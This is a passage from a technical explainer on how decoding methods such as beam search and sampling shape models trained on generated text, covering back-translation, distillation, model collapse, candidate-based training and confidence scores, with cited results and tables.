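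Temperature affects vocabulary more consistently than style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes the texts used in that comparison, reports that vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 for every model in English and all but one in Czech. At both temperatures, several Anthropic models came close to the variety of human texts.

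## What happens when models are trained on decoded outputs

Developers often train a model on text that another model generated. The decoding method used to generate the text affects what the new model learns, and the effect depends on how the text is used. In back-translation, the generated text is the input of each training example, and a person wrote the output. In distillation, the generated text is the output that the new model learns to imitate. In repeated training, each model learns from text that its predecessor generated, so a small shift away from the original data can grow from one round to the next.

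### Back-translation

Sentence pairs translated by people are scarce, but text in a single language is plentiful. A developer who wants a better English-to-German system and has a large collection of German news can train a German-to-English model on the available pairs, use it to translate the news into English, and add the results to the training data. Only the English side of the new pairs is synthetic, so the final system still learns to write German from text that people wrote.

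In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) tested how the decoding method used to generate the synthetic side of the training pairs affects the final system. They started with 5.2 million real English–German pairs and added 24 million synthetic ones. One method added noise to beam search outputs by deleting 10% of the words, replacing another 10% with a filler token, and moving words by up to three positions. The table gives the final system's average BLEU over five test sets. They also trained a simple language model on human English text and measured the perplexity of each kind of synthetic English.

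| Synthetic English | BLEU of the final system | Perplexity of the English text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.00 | 75 (human text) |
| Beam search, width 5 | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy decoding | 31.96 | not measured |
| Sampling from the ten most probable tokens | 32.94 | 87 |
| Ancestral sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with added noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

With the same German sentences, samples improved the system by 2.5 points and beam search outputs by only 0.8. Beam search text was the most predictable, slightly more so than human text. It was also very easy to learn from, and the final system's perplexity on it was below 2 after five passes through the data. Edunov and colleagues argue that examples this easy teach a model little. Showing the real pairs more often during training helped a lot when the synthetic text came from beam search or greedy decoding, but was unnecessary with samples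 or noise.

Edunov and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that samples better represent the true variety of source sentences. Their perplexity figures fit this only loosely, because the samples were much further from human text than the beam search outputs. Label smoothing probably accounts for some of this difference. All their models used smoothing of 0.1, which, as the previous section explained, makes a perfectly trained model pick a token at random 10% of the time. Sampling from such a model therefore adds noise. One of their sampled translations begins with "Mr President", which has no counterpart in the German sentence.

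### How closely synthetic text should match real text

Graça, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation*, write down what back-translation is trying to approximate. Leaving out a correction for length, the ideal training loss for a system that translates a source sentence f into a target sentence e is

L = −Σₑ Pr(e) × Σ_f Pr(f | e) × log p(e | f)

Here Pr(e) is how often the target sentence e occurs, Pr(f | e) is how often f is its source sentence, and p is the system being trained. A collection of German news gives an estimate of Pr(e). Pr(f | e) is unknown for those sentences, so the reverse model and its decoder approximate it. Beam search puts all the weight on one source sentence, while ancestral sampling uses the reverse model's whole distribution. If the reverse model were perfect, sampling, unlike beam search, would give the right loss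 on average.

Graça and colleagues tested this on data that included the real source sentences. They trained an English–German reverse model on 1 million sentence pairs and had it recreate the German side of another 4.9 million. The table describes the recreated text and the German–English systems trained on it. Translation entropy measures how varied the word choices are, and training perplexity measures how hard the data were to fit.

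| German side of the 4.9 million pairs | Translation entropy | Training perplexity | BLEU, 2017 test set | BLEU, 2018 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.60 | 2.74 | 31.9 | 40.1 |
| Ancestral sampling | 3.13 | 9.07 | 31.0 | 37.9 |
| Ancestral sampling, no label smoothing | 2.93 | 5.17 | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| Sampling only tokens with a probability of at least 10% | 2.66 | 3.34 | 32.1 | 39.8 |
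| Real sentences | 2.91 | 5.18 | 33.5 | 40.0 |

Removing label smoothing made the samples match the real sentences almost exactly on both measures, but the system trained on those samples still translated worse than the one trained on beam search text. Matching overall statistics is not enough, because a sampled sentence can have a natural mix of words and still be a poor translation of the sentence it is paired with.

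This contradicts the finding of Edunov and colleagues that sampling clearly beats beam search, but they used a larger model and about five times as much synthetic text. Each target sentence usually comes with only one synthetic source, and Graça and colleagues expect this limitation to matter less as the data grow. In a second experiment with 4 million sentences of real news, sampling beat beam search by at most 0.9 points and lost by up to 1.3. Sampling therefore does not always have an advantage in back-translation, although its advantage was large in the largest experiment.

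### Back-translation with little data

Training on samples works less well when the reverse model is weak. When Edunov and colleagues repeated their comparison with only 80,000 real pairs, beam search outputs gave better results than samples, but with 640,000 pairs, samples were already better. The reverse model scored 13.5 BLEU with the smaller dataset and 24.3 with the larger one. Edunov and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's translations were so poor that the noise from sampling did more harm than good, while the system could still learn something from the regular outputs of beam search.

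Burchell, Birch and Heafield (2022), in *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, found that top-p sampling, a compromise between these extremes, nearly always gave the best systems. They studied Turkish and English, with 202,000 real pairs, and Icelandic and English, with about 4 million. Top-p sampling improved on training with real pairs alone by an average of 2.88 BLEU, compared with 2.24 for beam search. Ancestral sampling did slightly worse than top-p sampling. The comparison with beam search is not quite even, because the top-p data had three translations of each of 3 million sentences and the beam search data had one.

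Burchell and colleagues also measured how much the three translations of a sentence differed from one another. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 100, the synthetic Turkish translations scored 38 with beam search, 83 with top-p sampling and 87 with ancestral sampling. Some of this variety was worthless, because the sampled Icelandic text contained 11 million different words, compared with 0.8 million in the beam search text, and many of the additional words do not exist. Variety in wording appeared to help more than variety in sentence structure, but only while the translations remained accurate.

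### Noise as a label

Noise may help by letting the model recognise synthetic text, rather than by adding variety, as Caswell and colleagues proposed in *Tagged Back-Translation* (2019). A model that can tell synthetic input from real input can learn German from the synthetic pairs without treating their odd English as normal. If so, a developer could skip the noise and put a special tag in front of each synthetic sentence. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a system covering many languages, reports results that support this hypothesis.

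Two of the findings above fit this explanation. Text with a perplexity of 2,824 is easy to recognise as synthetic, and it worked as well as samples. Beam search text looks much like human text, so the model may have had no easy way to treat it differently. That would explain why showing the real pairs more often helped. Text sampled from the ten most probable tokens fits less well. Its perplexity of 87 was close to that of human text, but it improved BLEU by 1.9 points, more than twice as much as beam search text did. Either the variety of the text also helps, or a neural network can detect signs of synthetic text that a simple language model misses.

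Direct tests of tagging have given mixed results. *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) found that tags raised BLEU by 1.88 points over ordinary back-translation for English–German. For Vietnamese–English, tags raised the score by 0.3 points when the researchers compared single versions of each model and lowered it by 0.23 when they averaged several versions.

The effect of tagging back-translated data also depends on the language in which the test sentences were first written. Standard test sets have included both sentences first written in the source language and sentences first written in the target language, which people then translated into the source language. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) reports that tagging improved scores on sentences first written in the target language but lowered them on the others. Back-translated pairs also have an original target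 side and a translated source side, so the tag may teach the model to recognise translated input as well as machine-written input. An average over the whole test set can hide a loss on sentences first written in the source language, which are the kind real users would write.

### Distillation with beam search outputs

Knowledge distillation trains a model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is often larger. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced a version for translation that uses the teacher's whole outputs. Ideally, the student would minimise

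L = −Σ_t q(t | s) × log p(t | s)

where s is the source sentence, t ranges over all possible translations, q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so Kim and Rush replace the teacher's distribution with a single translation, the output of beam search. The loss then becomes −log p(ŷ | s), where ŷ is that output. In practice, a developer trains the teacher, has it translate all the source sentences in the training data with beam search, and trains the student on the results as if people had written them.

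In the worked example from the first section, a beam of width 2 always returns BC, so a student trained on these outputs learns to give B and then C a probability close to 1. Greedy decoding, which misses BC in the teacher, finds it in the student. The student gives almost no probability to outputs that begin with A, which made up half of the teacher's distribution.

Kim and Rush observed this concentration in an English–German system. The student had 84 million parameters and the teacher had 221 million.

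| Model | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam width 5 | Perplexity on human translations | Average probability of the greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student trained on human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student also trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student trained on the teacher's beam search outputs | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

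Kim and Rush trained a small student model on a teacher model's beam search outputs. This raised the student's BLEU score with greedy decoding by 4.2 points and almost removed its need for beam search. The student with greedy decoding translated about ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search, and its BLEU score was only 0.6 points lower. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better when it can use its parameters to model translations close to the teacher's most probable output instead of every possible translation.

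The student became a much worse model of human translation. Its perplexity rose from 8.2 to 22.7, which means the typical probability it gave each token of a human translation fell from 12% to 4.4%. Its translations still improved. The student very reliably produces one good translation, but it gives too little probability to the other good ones, which raises its perplexity.

Kim and Rush found that the teacher's greedy output had an average probability of about 1%, and that five candidates from beam search together covered only 2.8%. These measurements do not support their justification for using a single output, which was the suggestion that much of the teacher's probability lies on it. The student is therefore learning a simpler task than copying the teacher's distribution.

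The method also depends on search errors. Kim and Rush train the student on the teacher's mode, its most probable output, which they approximate with beam search. More than half of the exact modes of Stahlberg and Byrne's model were empty, so a student trained on them would learn to write nothing for most sentences. A narrow beam almost never returns the empty output, so the student gets the benefit of narrow targets without the empty ones.

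### Where narrow targets help and what they cost

Narrow targets are especially useful for non-autoregressive models, which save time by predicting all the tokens at once. Suppose a sentence has two equally good translations, "Many thanks" and "Thank you". A model that chooses each word independently gives "Many" and "Thank" 50% each in the first position, and "thanks" and "you" 50% each in the second. Half of its outputs are "Many you" or "Thank thanks". If the training data contain only "Many thanks", the model no longer mixes the two translations. *One Reference Is Not Enough* (2022) notes that distilled data are simpler and more predictable, which is why distillation has become a standard step in training such models.

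Distillation is now common even when the student is no smaller than the teacher. In *KD4MT*, de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 105 papers on distillation for machine translation. In almost half of them, the two models had the same number of parameters, so compression cannot have been the main purpose. Kim and Rush had already seen a gain without shrinking the model. They fine-tuned the teacher on the candidates in its own beam that were closest to the human translations, and greedy decoding then scored 19.6, about the same as beam search with the original teacher.

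In distillation, the student learns to reproduce any bias in the decoded text, whereas in back-translation beam search affects only the text that the system reads. Vanmassenhove and colleagues had their systems translate the source side of their own training data, as a teacher does in distillation. The feminine *présidente* appeared less than half as often in their Transformer's translations as in the human text, and the decoder of a student trained on those translations could make the word even rarer. de Gibert and colleagues list amplified bias and more frequent hallucination among the risks of distillation.

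### Several targets, and targets chosen by MBR decoding

Giving the student more than one translation of each sentence reduces the narrowing. de Gibert and colleagues report that combining several teacher outputs and mixing them with the original data produces stronger students than using a single output. They recommend generating several candidates and filtering them. If a developer has only one output for a sentence and it is poor, replacing it with the human translation is better than discarding the pair.

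De Gibert and colleagues also find that more varied decoding tends to produce better students for languages with little data. This seems to conflict with Edunov and colleagues' result for 80,000 pairs, but the teachers differ. In much of the work they describe, the teacher is a large pretrained model, whose samples are probably much better than those of a model trained from scratch on 80,000 pairs.

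More recent work chooses the target by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which picks the output that is on average most similar to the model's other outputs, as a later section describes. de Gibert and colleagues cite work from 2024, including a study by Finkelstein and Freitag, in which a large language model generates many translations and the student is trained on those chosen by this kind of selection. The method will rarely select an empty output or a copy of the source sentence, however probable, because these are unlike most of the model's other translations. After training, the student can produce translations like the selected ones in one pass, without generating and comparing many candidates.

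A student trained on one MBR-selected translation per sentence still learns to concentrate its probability on one wording, although that wording is likely to be more typical than the mode. Producing MBR targets also takes a lot of compute, because the teacher has to generate many candidates for every training sentence.

### Model collapse and finite samples

Developers collect training data from the web, where text written by language models is spreading. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, study what happens when each new model learns from the previous model's output. They call the gradual loss of information about the original data "model collapse". Rare events disappear first, and after many rounds the model may produce almost no variety.

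Their theory is based on random sampling with a limited number of draws. Suppose a model learns its data perfectly and writes M words at random, and the next model learns only from those words. A word with a probability of 1/M appears once on average, but it has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and then no later model can produce it. Words keep disappearing until only one is left, after which nothing can change. The chance that a particular word is the last one left equals its original probability.

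This process is slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that a word that occurs λ times in the original data is still present after k rounds with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

After nine rounds, the chance that a word survives is at least 10.5% if it occurred once, 67% if it occurred ten times and 99.998% if it occurred a hundred times. The proof assumes that words are independent and that learning is nearly perfect. The result suggests that finite sampling by itself removes rare words quickly and common words hardly at all.

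### The decoder in the best-known collapse experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens, using beam search with a width of 5 rather than random sampling. These continuations became the training data for the next model, and so on for nine rounds. Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some to which it assigned very low probability. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the ninth model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

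The theory leaves out the bias that beam search introduces. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that greedy decoding and beam search produce too many high-probability sequences even when the model matches the data perfectly. In the worked example, a model trained on a thousand random samples from the first model would be almost the same as the first model. But a thousand outputs from a beam of width 2 would all be BC, so a model trained on them would lose every other output in one round.

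Decoder bias can remove the spread of a distribution much faster than finite sampling does. Suppose that each round fits a bell curve to 10,000 numbers and draws the next 10,000 from it. Suresh and colleagues find that finite sampling alone takes roughly as many rounds as there are numbers, here about 10,000, to remove the spread. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues describe a decoder's bias as a factor that shrinks the spread in every round. With a factor of 0.9, only 35% of the spread remains after ten rounds. More data slow the loss from finite sampling but not the loss from the decoder's bias.

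Shumailov and colleagues noticed many repeated phrases in their generated text and tested whether the repetition caused the collapse. When they penalised repetition during decoding, the later models became even worse, with about twice the original perplexity. This does not show that beam search is harmless, because the penalty forces it to take less probable tokens wherever it would have repeated itself. The resulting text is distorted in a different way and is still not a fair sample of the model's distribution.

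### Collapse under different decoders

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran the same kind of experiment with six decoders. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). Given the first 256 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, each model generated the next 256. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous round's text. The table gives perplexity on human text, where lower is better, and MAUVE, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely generated text resembles human text.

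| Decoder | GPT-2 perplexity, round 9 | GPT-2 MAUVE, round 9 | SmolLM2 perplexity, round 9 | SmolLM2 MAUVE, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any synthetic data | 29.3 | – | 13.36 | – |
| Greedy decoding | 82.74 | 1.00 | 90.24 | 1.12 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 78.06 | 1.29 | 88.90 | 1.09 |
| Ancestral sampling | 58.64 | 7.18 | 14.76 | 83.82 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.55 | 22.69 | 23.70 | 21.66 |
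| Sampling from the 50 most probable tokens | 48.36 | 70.01 | 19.01 | 68.41 |
| Top-p sampling, 95% | 48.96 | 57.41 | 21.80 | 67.37 |

SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13.36 to 88.90 with beam search, but only to 14.76 with ancestral sampling. The models, the data and the number of rounds were the same, so the decoder accounts for nearly all of the damage in the beam search runs. Much of the problem was there before the first round of retraining. The beam search outputs of the SmolLM2 model trained on human text scored 6.8 for diversity, compared with 88.8 for human text, because they were full of the loops described in an earlier section.

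The share of tokens in human text for which SmolLM2's most probable guess was right fell from 47.9% to 44.0% with beam search, a small change next to the rise in perplexity. The model had mostly stopped giving a reasonable probability to words other than its first choice. Kim and Rush's students changed in the same way, but losing alternative wordings is tolerable in a translation system and not in a model that continues open-ended text.

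Ancestral sampling was the worst of the random methods for GPT-2. By the ninth round, its text was very hard to read and more varied than human text, with a diversity score of 99.8. This is likely because GPT-2 is a weaker model, so its samples contain more mistakes, which each new model learns as if they were normal text. Decoders that leave out improbable tokens remove some of these mistakes but also narrow the distribution. When Drayson and colleagues mixed human text into GPT-2's training data, sampling from the 50 most probable tokens made the generated text more predictable over the rounds, while ancestral sampling made it less predictable.

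Even a mild preference for probable tokens adds up. If each model learned perfectly from the previous model's samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.9, the ninth model would behave like the first at a temperature of about 0.39. Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% would shift to 74% and 26%. At this temperature, SmolLM2's diversity score fell from 83 to 24.

These experiments used small models, fine-tuning instead of training from scratch, and only one kind of task. Drayson and colleagues included greedy decoding and beam search mainly for completeness and comparison with Shumailov and colleagues, since developers rarely use them for open-ended text. The result does not suggest that web text from chat systems, which mostly sample, will cause as much damage as the beam search runs did, but it doesn't show that such text is harmless either. As the previous section described, instruction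 tuning can narrow a model's distribution before any decoding, and neither experiment included instruction-tuned models.

### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit over many rounds. Four concern the generated data: loss of variety, loss or blending of distinct groups, loss of rare cases, or the appearance of things that never occur in reality. The last concerns how much a model gains from more training data.

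Whether Drayson and colleagues' results count as collapse depends on the definition. SmolLM2's rise from 13.36 to 14.76 under ancestral sampling is a collapse if any increase in error counts, but not if the increase has to be catastrophic. GPT-2's samples became more varied with each round, so they did not collapse in the sense of losing variety, but they came to include a lot of text that no person would write.

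Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same test to Shumailov and colleagues' work. In the 2023 version of the language-model experiment, perplexity on human text rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is not a collapse under three of the eight definitions: error that grows without limit, the loss or blending of distinct groups, and the loss of rare cases. Shumailov and colleagues call it a collapse because later models wrote text that the first would never have produced, which fits a different definition. The lasting rise in perplexity would also count under the definition that covers any increase in error. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that in Shumailov and colleagues' simplest theoretical model, the number of rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so total collapse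 would take trillions of rounds with a dataset the size of the web.

That calculation assumes random sampling, and a biased decoder would make the process much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues list conditions that a realistic study of collapse should meet, such as growing datasets and improving data quality, but do not mention decoding. They expect models to lose rare cases to some extent and consider this a real threat, especially to minority groups, but they cannot say how fast it will happen.

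### Keeping human data

Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that the most alarming studies discard all earlier data after each round, whereas on the real web, human text stays available and synthetic text accumulates beside it. They cite experiments and proofs that error grows without limit when each round replaces the data, but not when the data accumulate, even though the human share keeps shrinking. If every round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, human text makes up half of the data after one round and a tenth after nine.

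Shumailov and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly, even with beam search. Drayson and colleagues found that human data slowed the decline, but their models still got worse over nine rounds when half of the available text was human. Keeping synthetic text from earlier rounds made almost no difference. They held the amount of training data fixed, while the studies that found accumulation helpful trained on everything available. Other researchers, whom Schaeffer and colleagues also cite, hold that some loss persists as long as synthetic text makes up a fixed share of the data. The two positions are compatible, because an error can stop growing and still remain higher than it would be with human text alone.

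Developers can also try to reduce the influence of synthetic text when they do not know which text is synthetic. Drayson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise machine-written text and made documents that looked more human more likely to be selected. With equal amounts of human and synthetic text, this prevented the decline in both models and gave better results than training on the human text alone. The gain over using all the text was largest for GPT-2 with ancestral sampling, where the final perplexity was 26% lower. The other settings improved by 1.5% to 7.4%.

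Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues change the training loss instead. A fine-tuned model gives its own outputs higher probabilities than it gives unfamiliar human text, so their loss ignores every token to which the model in training already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Decoders that favour high probability produce these tokens too often. The tests had six stages, each of which added new human text, while the human share of the data fell from 100% to about 15%. Models trained this way could be trained on about 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance dropped.

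## Using a beam's candidates to stand for all possible outputs

Kim and Rush's distillation uses a single output in place of an average over everything a teacher model might write. Many other methods need a similar average. A training method may need the average quality of a model's translations, and a confidence measure may need an answer's average agreement with the other answers the model could have given. There are too many possible outputs to list, so these methods often run one beam search, rescale the candidates' probabilities to sum to 1, and use them to average over the candidates.

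### The error of a truncated average

Let f(y) be the quantity of interest for output y, such as a quality score between 0 and 1. Its true average μ weights every output by its probability. Suppose the list has total probability m, the average of f over the list is μ_in after rescaling, and the average over all other outputs is μ_out. Then

μ = m × μ_in + (1 − m) × μ_out

A method that reports μ_in therefore makes an error of

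μ_in − μ = (1 − m) × (μ_in − μ_out)

The error from using the listed outputs' average for all outputs is the probability outside the list multiplied by the difference between the averages of the listed and missing outputs. It is zero if the list holds all the probability or if the two averages are equal.

In the worked example from the first section, a beam of width 2 returns BC (0.36) and one A output (0.10). Let f be 1 for outputs that begin with B and 0 for the rest, so the true average is 0.40. The estimate from the list is 0.36/0.46 = 0.78. The outputs missing from the list have a total probability of 0.54, and the only one that begins with B is BD (0.04). So μ_out is 0.04/0.54 = 0.07, and the error is 0.54 × (0.78 − 0.07) = 0.38.

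The alternative is to draw M outputs by ancestral sampling and take their plain average. The typical error of this average is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of f across the model's outputs. Here σ is 0.49, so the average of two samples is typically off by 0.35, slightly less than the beam's error. A beam of width 8 lists every possible output, so its estimate has no error, while the average of eight samples is still typically off by 0.17.

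Sampling errors don't consistently go in one direction, so they largely cancel over many training examples. Beam search returns the same candidates every time for a given model and input. If those candidates are usually better than the model's other outputs, the errors tend to go in the same direction and add up across examples.

### Minimum risk training

Ordinary training takes no account of how good the model's own translations are. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, minimise the average loss of those translations instead, using negative BLEU as the loss. They average over a small set S:

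risk = Σ Q(y) × loss(y), where Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

Both sums run over S, which contains the reference and up to 100 sampled translations without duplicates. Shen and colleagues considered using the most probable translations, but sampling was faster and simpler on graphics processors.

The exponent α worked best at 0.005, which makes the candidates' weights in Q nearly equal. If one candidate is 485 million times as probable as another, its weight is only 1.1 times as large. The result is close to a plain average over distinct candidates, so it is a poor estimate of the average under the model's probabilities.

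The method still improved translation, raising BLEU by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English test sets, by 1.4 for English–French and by 1.6 for English–German. Two people compared 100 Chinese–English translations without knowing which system produced them. They preferred the new system's translation for 53% to 54% of sentences and the old one's for 22% to 25%.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, prove that training on Q does not optimise the model's expected score, and can settle on parameters that are not a local optimum for it. This happens because the weights in Q are rescaled to add up to 1 over the set, so one candidate can gain weight only if others in the set lose it, whereas in the model's real distribution that probability could come from any output.

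They also doubt that the score always causes the gains from this kind of training. They simulated REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples tokens and raises the probability of those with high rewards. Even when every token had the same reward, a single step usually made the most probable tokens more probable. In a real translation system trained with a BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while BLEU rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

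In practice the bias may matter little. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) compared minimum risk training with a policy gradient method, which uses an unbiased estimate. At beam width 5, the policy gradient method raised the BLEU score from 34.12 to 34.24, and minimum risk training raised it to 34.68. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias, because minimum risk training used five samples per sentence and the policy gradient method used one.

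### Beam candidates against sampled candidates

In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) compared beam search and sampling as sources of candidates. They trained German–English systems with a loss like that of Shen and colleagues, using candidate lists of several sizes. Beam search candidates gave better validation scores than sampled ones at every size.

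The likely reason is that the system later translates with beam search, so it will have to choose between beam candidates. Edunov and colleagues also found that regenerating the candidates at every training step gave a test score of 32.85, compared with 32.44 for lists made once in advance, although the fixed lists made training 26 times as fast. A model can quickly learn to rank an old list correctly while its search finds new bad outputs.

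They weight each candidate by its average probability per token, which is the same as setting α to 1/T for an output of T tokens, or 0.05 for 20 tokens. As in minimum risk training, the weights are much flatter than the model's distribution.

Unlike Shen and colleagues, they left the reference out of the candidate list. When they included it, the model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the reference slightly ahead, which ruined the candidates. A loss on rescaled probabilities depends only on the ratios between the candidates' probabilities, so it does not stop the model from moving probability to outputs outside the list. Adding the ordinary token-by-token loss counters this, and the combined loss scored 32.85, against 32.45 for the list loss alone.

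### Ranking candidates without averaging

A training method can avoid the average by requiring only that the model give better candidates higher probabilities than worse ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) show in *BRIO* why this might help. They had BART, a standard summarisation model, write several summaries of each news article, then picked the best and the worst by ROUGE. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely more than chance.

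Their loss for a better candidate i and a worse candidate j is

max(0, s_j − s_i + margin)

where s is the length-normalised log-probability and the margin grows with the distance between the two in the quality ranking. If the better summary has a score of −0.8, the worse one −0.7 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the better summary leads by 0.1. After training with this loss and the ordinary one, the model ranked 79.6% of the pairs correctly, and ROUGE-1 on CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 44.29 to 47.78.

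The candidates' probabilities are not rescaled, so the probability outside the list does not enter the loss. The ranking loss still has to be combined with the ordinary loss, because a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, though it could still choose well among summaries written by BART.

The candidates came from diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalises a group for repeating another group's tokens. Ordinary beam candidates often differ by only a word or two, so they leave little difference in quality to learn from.

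Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, compared three sources of training candidates on four summarisation datasets. Training on candidates from ordinary beam search improved average ROUGE by 3.70% over the model without ranking training, compared with 3.51% for top-p sampling and 3.26% for diverse beam search. The source therefore mattered much less than the training itself, at least when beam search also produced the final summaries. The form of the loss mattered slightly more than the source. A pairwise ranking loss gained 4.27%, and a loss that maximises the rescaled average quality, as in minimum risk training, gained 3.47%.

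Calibrated models also no longer needed length normalisation, blocking of repeated phrases or a carefully chosen beam width. This suggests that training on candidates can correct some of the model errors that make a thorough search harmful.

*BRIDO* (2025) extends *BRIO*, the method of Liu and colleagues, by also ranking candidates by how well they agree with one another. It scored higher than *BRIO* on every measure of factual consistency and on every quality rating by a language model. Agreement is averaged over the candidates in a list, so a list of near-copies would make any summary in it look well supported. Using diverse beam search reduces this risk.

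### Beam candidates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise the average reward over its own outputs, so its estimates normally rely on samples from the model. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) rejects beam search as a substitute because beam search's outputs are not draws from any well-defined distribution and would substantially bias the estimates.

Recommendation systems are an exception, because many of them run beam search in use and show customers the resulting list, so that list is what needs to improve. *OneRec-Think* (2025) trains a model that reasons before it recommends an item, which it writes as a short sequence of tokens. Most attempts miss the item the customer chose next, so rewarding single outputs would give almost all zeros. The reward is instead the number of matching tokens in the closest of the K items that a beam search returns. *Reinforced Preference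 Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) uses beam search to keep all the responses in training different.

Pruning is another reason to match the decoder. *BEAR* (2026) found that beam search pruned the large majority of the correct items that the model ranked among its most probable. It proposes a training method that accounts for this pruning.

Training with too wide a beam can lower a model's scores. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a one-billion-parameter model to write outputs that follow a formal grammar, using three sampled outputs and several beam candidates. Raising the training beam from 3 to 10 lowered the score on one task from 0.570 to 0.470 and slightly improved two others. Tripling the number of samples changed little. *GrammarRL* suggests that a wide search shifts the candidates away from what the model normally writes. The wide beam also differed from the greedy decoding used in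 evaluation.

### Confidence in short answers

One way to judge how sure a model is of an answer is to compare it with other answers the model might have given. The dissimilarity score does this by averaging 1 − s(y, y*), where y* is the model's answer, y is another possible answer, and s measures from 0 to 1 how closely the two agree in meaning. Most systems estimate the score from about ten sampled answers.

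Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* that sampling is wasteful when answers are short. With ten samples per question from Gemma 3 4B, 30% to 50% of answers of two to four tokens repeated an earlier one. Beam candidates are all different, so Fadeeva and colleagues average over ten of them, weighting each by its rescaled probability.

By the formulas above, the beam is more accurate than M samples when

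(1 − m) × |μ_in − μ_out| < σ/√M

Nobody can observe μ_out, so Fadeeva and colleagues look for a guarantee that depends only on m. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the averages is at most 1 and σ is at most ½. They put both limits into the condition and conclude that the beam must do better when m is above 1 − 1/(2√M). For ten candidates this threshold is 84.2%, and 22.7% of questions from the TriviaQA quiz dataset reached it.

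This guarantee overstates the list's accuracy relative to sampling, because it assumes σ is ½, its largest possible value, and sampling is more accurate when σ is smaller. Suppose the list holds 85% of the probability, all its answers agree with y*, and all the others disagree. The true score is 0.15 and the list gives 0, an error of 0.15. Here σ is √(0.85 × 0.15) ≈ 0.36, so the typical error from ten samples is 0.36/√10 ≈ 0.11.

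Any difference between the two averages adds to the variance σ², which is therefore at least m(1 − m)(μ_in − μ_out)². Substituting this bound into the condition gives a correct threshold of m > M/(M + 1), or 90.9% for ten candidates. At most 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions can reach this threshold.

Both thresholds describe the worst case, and the beam can do better even well below them. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six short-answer datasets, including quiz questions, questions about a passage and multiple-choice tests. They measured how well the confidence score picks out bad answers to discard, where 1 means discarding answers in the ideal order and 0 means discarding them in a random order.

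| Model | Ten samples | Ten beam candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Beam candidates did better for every model and for the four other agreement scores in the main comparison. Many of the gains are at most twice the margin of error, so their consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain.

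A method that ranks answers better does not necessarily estimate the average over all possible outputs more accurately. On 500 TriviaQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.623 with its ten candidates weighted by probability and 0.668 with them weighted equally, even though equal weights ignore the model's distribution. Probability weights did slightly better in the other three settings.

### Why long answers are different

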